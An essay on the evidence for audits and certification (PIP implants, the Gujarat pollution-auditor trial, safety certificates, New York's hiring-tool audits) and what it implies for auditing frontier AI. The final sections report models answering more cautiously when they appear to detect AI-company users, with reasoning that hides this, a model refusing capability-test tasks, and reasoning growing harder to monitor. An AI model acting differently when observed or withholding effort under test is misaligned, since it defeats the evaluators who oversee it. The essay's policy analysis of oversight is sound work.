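*The Audit Society* (1997), by the accounting professor Michael Power, describes auditing as a ritual. Governments and investors ask auditors to vouch for things that are hard to observe, such as the quality of teaching. Auditors can't sit through thousands of lessons, so they examine the system a school uses to check its own lessons. The school then works to make that system easy to examine. A clean report reassures everyone, although nobody has looked closely at a lesson. If a scandal follows, people usually call for more auditing, so failures rarely discredit the method.

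If Power is right, audit results should correlate more strongly with the state of the paperwork than with outcomes the auditor didn't measure, and staff should spend more time on documentation and less on the work it describes.

Lauren Edelman, a sociologist of law at Berkeley, studied how American employers responded to the civil rights laws of the 1960s. The laws banned discrimination but gave little detail about what employers had to do. Employers set up visible structures, such as equal opportunity offices and complaint procedures, some effective and some for show. Personnel managers and lawyers came to treat these structures as compliance in themselves. Eventually many judges did too, often without asking whether the structures had reduced discrimination, so courts were in effect judging employers by a standard the employers had written.

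Edelman and her colleagues tested her theory by reading about a thousand federal court opinions from 1965 to 1999 to see whether judges asked for evidence that employers' structures worked. They found that judges increasingly deferred to those structures over time.

In the United States, developers published AI safety frameworks before lawmakers required them, which resembles the start of Edelman's account. Whether the rest of that account follows depends on whether regulators and courts ask for proof that a framework's measures work.

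### The PIP breast implants

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) had a certified quality system and sold breast implants to several hundred thousand women. In 2010 French inspectors found that it had been filling many of them with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved medical kind. These implants were more likely to rupture.

The German firm TÜV Rheinland had certified PIP's quality system as a notified body, a type of outside assessor that the AI Act also uses. According to a 2017 judgment of the EU's Court of Justice, TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit in advance. It never examined the company's business records or ordered tests on the implants. PIP's founder told police that he had ordered staff to hide the truth from the inspectors.

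PIP's quality system described a product that the company often wasn't making. A woman who sued TÜV Rheinland argued that invoices and delivery notes would have revealed this, because PIP hadn't bought enough approved silicone for the implants it sold. The court ruled that EU law at the time did not generally require a notified body to look at such records, test devices or visit unannounced, but did require it to act on evidence of a problem. The EU's 2017 medical device regulation now requires unannounced audits at least once every five years.

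The PIP breast implant case is a single example, famous because the system failed, so it can't show how often auditors certify dangerous products. It does show that an auditor who relies on documents the company has prepared can miss a deliberate fraud for a decade. An AI auditor who never checks that the tested model is the one on sale could be deceived in the same way.

### The Gujarat experiment

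A trial in the Indian state of Gujarat measured the effect of a regulator changing auditors' incentives. Since 1996 the state had required highly polluting factories to hire an auditor, who visited three times a year and reported pollution readings to the regulator. The rules looked strict. Each audit team needed technical qualifications and a new licence every two years, could audit at most 15 plants a year, and could lose its licence for false reports. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row.

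But the plants chose and paid the auditors. They paid about 24,000 rupees per audit on average, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost around 40,000. Some auditors were evidently reporting readings they hadn't taken.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, studied 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly put about half under a new system for two years, which differed from the old one in four ways:

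- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning the plant.
- In the second year, the auditors whose readings came closest to the engineers' earned more.

The engineers also checked a sample of plants under the old system, so the researchers could compare auditors' figures with independent ones in both groups.

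| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Dust readings that auditors placed just below the legal limit (75–100% of it) | 73% | 39% |
| Dust readings that the engineers found in that range | 19% | 14% |
| Extra readings, across all pollutants, that auditors reported as legal compared with the engineers | 29 percentage points | 5 percentage points |

Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the dust limit, while the engineers found that 59% did. The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80% but did not end them, as the 39% in the table shows. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported higher pollution at the plants in the new one, so the improvement didn't come from hiring more honest firms.

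About six months after the last audits, plants in the new system also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary). This result is less certain than the one on honesty. The estimate falls to 0.11 if the most extreme 1% of readings are capped, although Duflo and colleagues give reasons to think those readings were genuine. Nearly all the reduction was in water pollution, and the share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed.

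The dirtiest plants made most of the reductions in pollution, probably because they had the most to fear from the regulator. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where it was less than 1.5 times the limit. In the year before the trial, about a tenth of the plants had lost their electricity or water at least once. More honest audits gave better information to a regulator that was already willing to act.

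The researchers tested the four changes as a package, so the trial can't show how much each one contributed. The accuracy bonus and the engineers' checks both seem to have helped, though the evidence for this doesn't come from random assignment. Reported pollution jumped when the bonus began, and auditors whose work the engineers had recently checked became more accurate at plants under the old system, presumably because they realised that checks could happen there too. The trial also lasted only two years, and auditors might eventually have found ways to collude with the people who checked them.

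### Safer workplaces and safety certificates

The trial avoided a problem called selection, which affects most research on certificates. Firms that are already safe may be more likely to seek a certificate because they expect to pass. If so, certified firms would have better records even if certification did nothing.

*Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?* (Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel, 2024) examines whether workplaces certified to OHSAS 18001, a standard for managing health and safety at work, are safer. Like the AI management standards, OHSAS 18001 requires procedures and doesn't set targets such as a maximum number of injuries. The study combined certification records from 1995 to 2016 with injury data from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. According to BSI's *Management standards and certification proven to significantly increase performance throughout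 an organisation*, it covered roughly 300 certified workplaces and paired each with a similar uncertified one.

As an invented example, suppose ordinary factories have 12 injuries a year and factories about to seek a certificate have 10, a gap due to selection. The researchers pair each factory seeking a certificate with an uncertified one that also has 10. A few years later, the uncertified factories average 9 injuries and the certified ones 7.2. The fall from 10 to 9 would have happened anyway, so the estimated effect of the certificate is the further reduction from 9 to 7.2, or 20%.

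Viswanathan and colleagues found that workplaces that sought certificates already had fewer injuries and illnesses than comparable ones, and that certification then reduced cases by an estimated 20%. Cases in which a worker had to change jobs or restrict their duties fell by 24%.

This is the best evidence here that a certified management system can improve safety, but it is weaker than evidence from a randomised trial. A new manager who cares about safety might apply for the certificate and replace the dangerous machines in the same year, and matching on past injuries wouldn't separate the manager's effect from the standard's. Employers also supply the injury counts, and certification might change how they record minor cases. BSI, which sells certification, overstates the evidence when it says the research was able to "conclusively prove" the benefit.

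Selection can also make certification look harmful. In *OHSAS 18001 certification and work accidents*, Heras-Saizarbitoria, Boiral and colleagues (2019) analysed a survey of 5,147 Spanish firms and found that certificates were more common in dangerous industries. Certified firms had slightly fewer minor accidents, 54 per 1,000 employees against 62, but the difference could have been chance. Their rate of fatal accidents was much higher, 0.59 against 0.05, a statistically significant difference. This doesn't show that certification causes deaths, because a building company has more fatal accidents than an estate agency and also more reason to show customers that it takes safety seriously. Heras-Saizarbitoria and colleagues connect this to symbolic adoption, in which firms under pressure seek a certificate to look legitimate.

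Other research leaves the same question open. IWH's *Study finds COR employers have lower rates of serious injuries* reports that Canadian firms in a certification programme had 12% to 17% fewer serious injuries, but the study couldn't determine whether the programme was the reason. A review by the ATSB, Australia's transport safety investigator, found several studies in which organisations with certified safety systems had fewer accidents, but the studies differed on which parts of the systems mattered most. A regulator that copies a whole system might therefore require a good deal of useless paperwork along with the parts that improve safety.

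### New York City's audits of hiring tools

In July 2023 New York City began to enforce Local Law 144, the first law to require bias audits of commercial AI tools. Employers that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion must hire an independent auditor to examine them every year. They must also publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates. The auditor calculates how often the tool selects people of each sex and ethnic group, then divides each group's rate by the highest rate. A ratio below 0.8 breaks the four-fifths rule, a US hiring guideline, but Local Law 144 allows any ratio as long as the employer publishes it.

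Few employers published audit reports or notices to candidates under New York City's Local Law 144, which covers automated hiring tools. For *Null Compliance* (2024), by Wright and colleagues, 155 students checked 391 employers a few months after the law took effect and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. The law covers a tool only if it replaces or substantially assists human judgement, and each employer decides whether its own tool does. An employer without a report might not use such a tool, might have decided that its tool fell outside the law, or might have kept a bad result private. The researchers called this situation "null compliance", because outsiders can't tell whether an employer without a report is breaking the law.

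Nearly all the ratios in the published reports were above 0.8. That could mean that the tools were fair, or that employers with unfair tools didn't publish their reports.

A second study, *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025), examined 116 audits found by November 2024. It found that just over half included at least one ratio below 0.8, and that many of the numbers meant little. Most reports used real hiring data, but an auditor could pool data from several employers, so a company's audit might include few or none of its own applicants. About one in six reports used test data instead. In one audit, a random number generator produced the applicants' scores, so the results did not measure how the tool treats real people.

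Missing data was a more common problem. In 83% of the audits, the sex or ethnicity of some applicants was unknown, and the calculation left those applicants out. If x applicants are missing, and all of them belong to one group, that group's true selection rate lies between

selected ÷ (applied + x) and (selected + x) ÷ (applied + x)

where "selected" and "applied" count only the people whose group is known. Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, a ratio of 0.9. Another 50 applicants did not give their sex. If all 50 were women and the tool rejected them, its rate for women would be 45 out of 150, or 30%, and the ratio would fall to 0.6. If it selected all 50, the ratio would be about 1.27. The published 0.9 could hide either.

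When Gerchick and colleagues did this calculation for the audits that disclosed how many people were missing, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. They acknowledge that the missing people are unlikely to all belong to one group. Under the milder assumption that the missing people resembled the known applicants, the figure was 28%.

The city agency that enforces the law rarely noticed such faults. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, published a review of the agency's first two years of enforcement. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the agency had examined 32 published audits and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff examined the same 32 and found at least 17 potential cases. The agency hadn't used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's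 technology office. It relied on complaints from the public, but 75% of the Comptroller's test calls to the city's hotline never reached the agency. The agency has agreed to most of the recommended changes.

This history fits Power's theory fairly well, since auditors produced correct-looking tables with little connection to how employers used the tools. It fits Edelman's less well, because most employers didn't create the visible symbol. No study has shown whether the law made hiring fairer or less fair. To find out, researchers would need selection rates from before the law and from employers that never published an audit.

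### Audits of large platforms in the EU

The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms and search engines to have yearly independent audits, and the first reports came out in late 2024. The European Commission publicly designates the companies that must be audited, so a missing report is plainly a breach, which avoids one weakness of the New York law. The rules also restrict what other services an auditor may sell to the platform, ban fees that depend on the result, and require the platform to explain what it will do about the auditor's recommendations.

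The platform still chooses and pays its auditor, as Gujarat's plants did. Some of its duties are also hard to audit. An auditor can check whether the platform has a working archive of advertisements, but judging whether it has done enough about risks to elections or to teenagers' mental health is much harder. Without an agreed measure, the auditor may have to rely on the platform's own. Comparing auditors' opinions with the breaches that the Commission later finds on the same duties would measure how well auditors detect violations, though not whether users are safer.

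### Which features of an audit have measured effects

| Feature | Evidence | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Assigned auditors, pooled pay and repeat checks, with a later accuracy bonus | Randomised trial in Gujarat | More honest reports and probably less pollution, for the whole package |
| Accuracy bonus or repeat checks alone | Changes in auditors' reports during the trial | Each probably helps |
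| Certified management system | Matched comparison of US workplaces; weaker results elsewhere | A moderate effect is plausible, along with selection |
| Unannounced visits | The PIP fraud survived eight announced ones | Plausible, but PIP measures no effect |
| Publishing audit results | Local Law 144 | Outsiders can find bad audits; no measured effect on hiring |
| Licences, limits on workload and rotation of auditors | Gujarat already had all three | Not enough on their own |

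The last row resembles proposals to register or accredit AI auditors. Those measures may keep out incompetent auditors, but Gujarat's licensed engineers knew how to measure pollution and still filed false reports. Under the Illinois law, developers will choose and pay their auditors, which is the arrangement that the trial replaced.

### How far the results carry over to advanced AI

Researchers in Gujarat and in the OHSAS study could count what they wanted to reduce, but the catastrophes that frontier AI laws address are too rare for that. Suppose ten developers each have a 1% chance of causing one in any year, and good audits would halve that chance. Over ten years, the probability of no catastrophe is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%, without the audits and 0.995¹⁰⁰, or 61%, with them. A decade without a catastrophe would be less than twice as likely if the audits worked, so it would be only weak evidence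 that they did.

Researchers would have to study more frequent events instead, such as skipped tests, near misses and successful attempts to get past a safeguard. A regulator could run a small version of the Gujarat trial by having a second team repeat one in five of an auditor's checks. Because there are only a handful of frontier developers, it would make more sense to choose the checks at random than the companies. Even then, fewer skipped tests would mean less danger only if the tests were good.

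AI auditors have no instrument as reliable as the air sampling that the engineers in Gujarat could repeat to settle a dispute. In September 2026, Krywko reported in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that no standard exists for a rigorous audit of a frontier developer. METR's review of Anthropic ended with a best guess for much the same reason.

The model may also behave differently when it is being tested. The nonprofit laboratory Transluce gave frontier models the same tasks while varying who the user appeared to be, and the models tended to answer more cautiously when the user seemed to work for an AI company. The effect was small on average, but newer models' visible reasoning no longer shows that they have recognised the user. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors need to sample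 a model's behaviour when it doesn't detect that it is being observed. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, doubts that sampling ordinary conversations is enough, because it doesn't let auditors anticipate new problems. Both are probably right, since sampling can catch a model that behaves differently under test but can't predict what it will do in future.

Another difference is that Gujarat's plants had to keep dust below an imposed limit of 150 milligrams per cubic metre, while frontier developers mostly choose their own thresholds. Even an honest auditor may therefore only confirm that a company met a weak threshold, and paying auditors better wouldn't fix that.

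Martino Lena (2026) argues in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* that developers also present value judgements as technical methods. When GPT-6 Astra refused tasks in OpenAI's capability tests, the company counted the refusals as successes, assuming the model was able to help but unwilling. That choice is cautious because it risks overstating the danger. OpenAI also reported that the model's reasoning had become harder to monitor but released it anyway, treating the model's alignment as the main safeguard, which is harder to defend as caution. Martino Lena proposes that the AI Office list the points at which developers make such judgements and require developers to explain each one. This would make companies easier to compare, but a company could still make a bad choice as long as it explained it.

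The penalties also differ. A Gujarati plant that polluted heavily could lose its electricity, while a large developer that breaks its framework in California faces a fine it can easily afford. If the dirtiest plants cleaned up because they feared closure, accurate audits may change much less at such a developer. The AI Office's power to have a model withdrawn is closer to the Gujarat regulator's powers, but the Office hasn't yet shown how readily it will use it.

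The trial's finding about auditors probably applies to AI better than its finding about pollution. An auditor who wants next year's contract has much the same incentive to please the client, whether the client makes cloth or language models. There is less reason to expect that honest reports will make the models safer, because that also requires good tests, demanding limits and a regulator that acts on the results.

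### What records can still do

Even a poor audit leaves documents that somebody else can check. Because New York employers had to publish their audits, Gerchick and colleagues could show that the audits were weak. The Comptroller could re-examine the same 32 audits and find what the city had missed. In Gujarat, the auditors' own reports were suspicious because they put nearly three-quarters of plants just below a limit. There might have been an innocent explanation, such as plants cleaning up only as much as they had to, and it took the engineers' readings to rule that out. A regulator with several years of safety reports could look for the same pattern in AI, such as test scores that keep falling just under the threshold for stricter safeguards.

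Records also let later investigators ask questions that nobody thought of at the time. If a developer keeps the model, the prompts and the raw answers from a biosecurity test, specialists can rescore the answers when they have a better method. They may find that a model everyone considered safe in 2026 was unsafe, and that its successors have the same fault.

This works only if the company made a definite promise and kept accurate records. Developers that replace firm commitments with goals give investigators less to compare with their conduct, and a company willing to hide silicone from inspectors will also hide a test result. The evidence may also arrive too late, as PIP's invoices could help explain the fraud in court, but by then the women already had the implants. Such records are more useful to an investigator who reads them after a near miss, while there is still time to withdraw the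 model.
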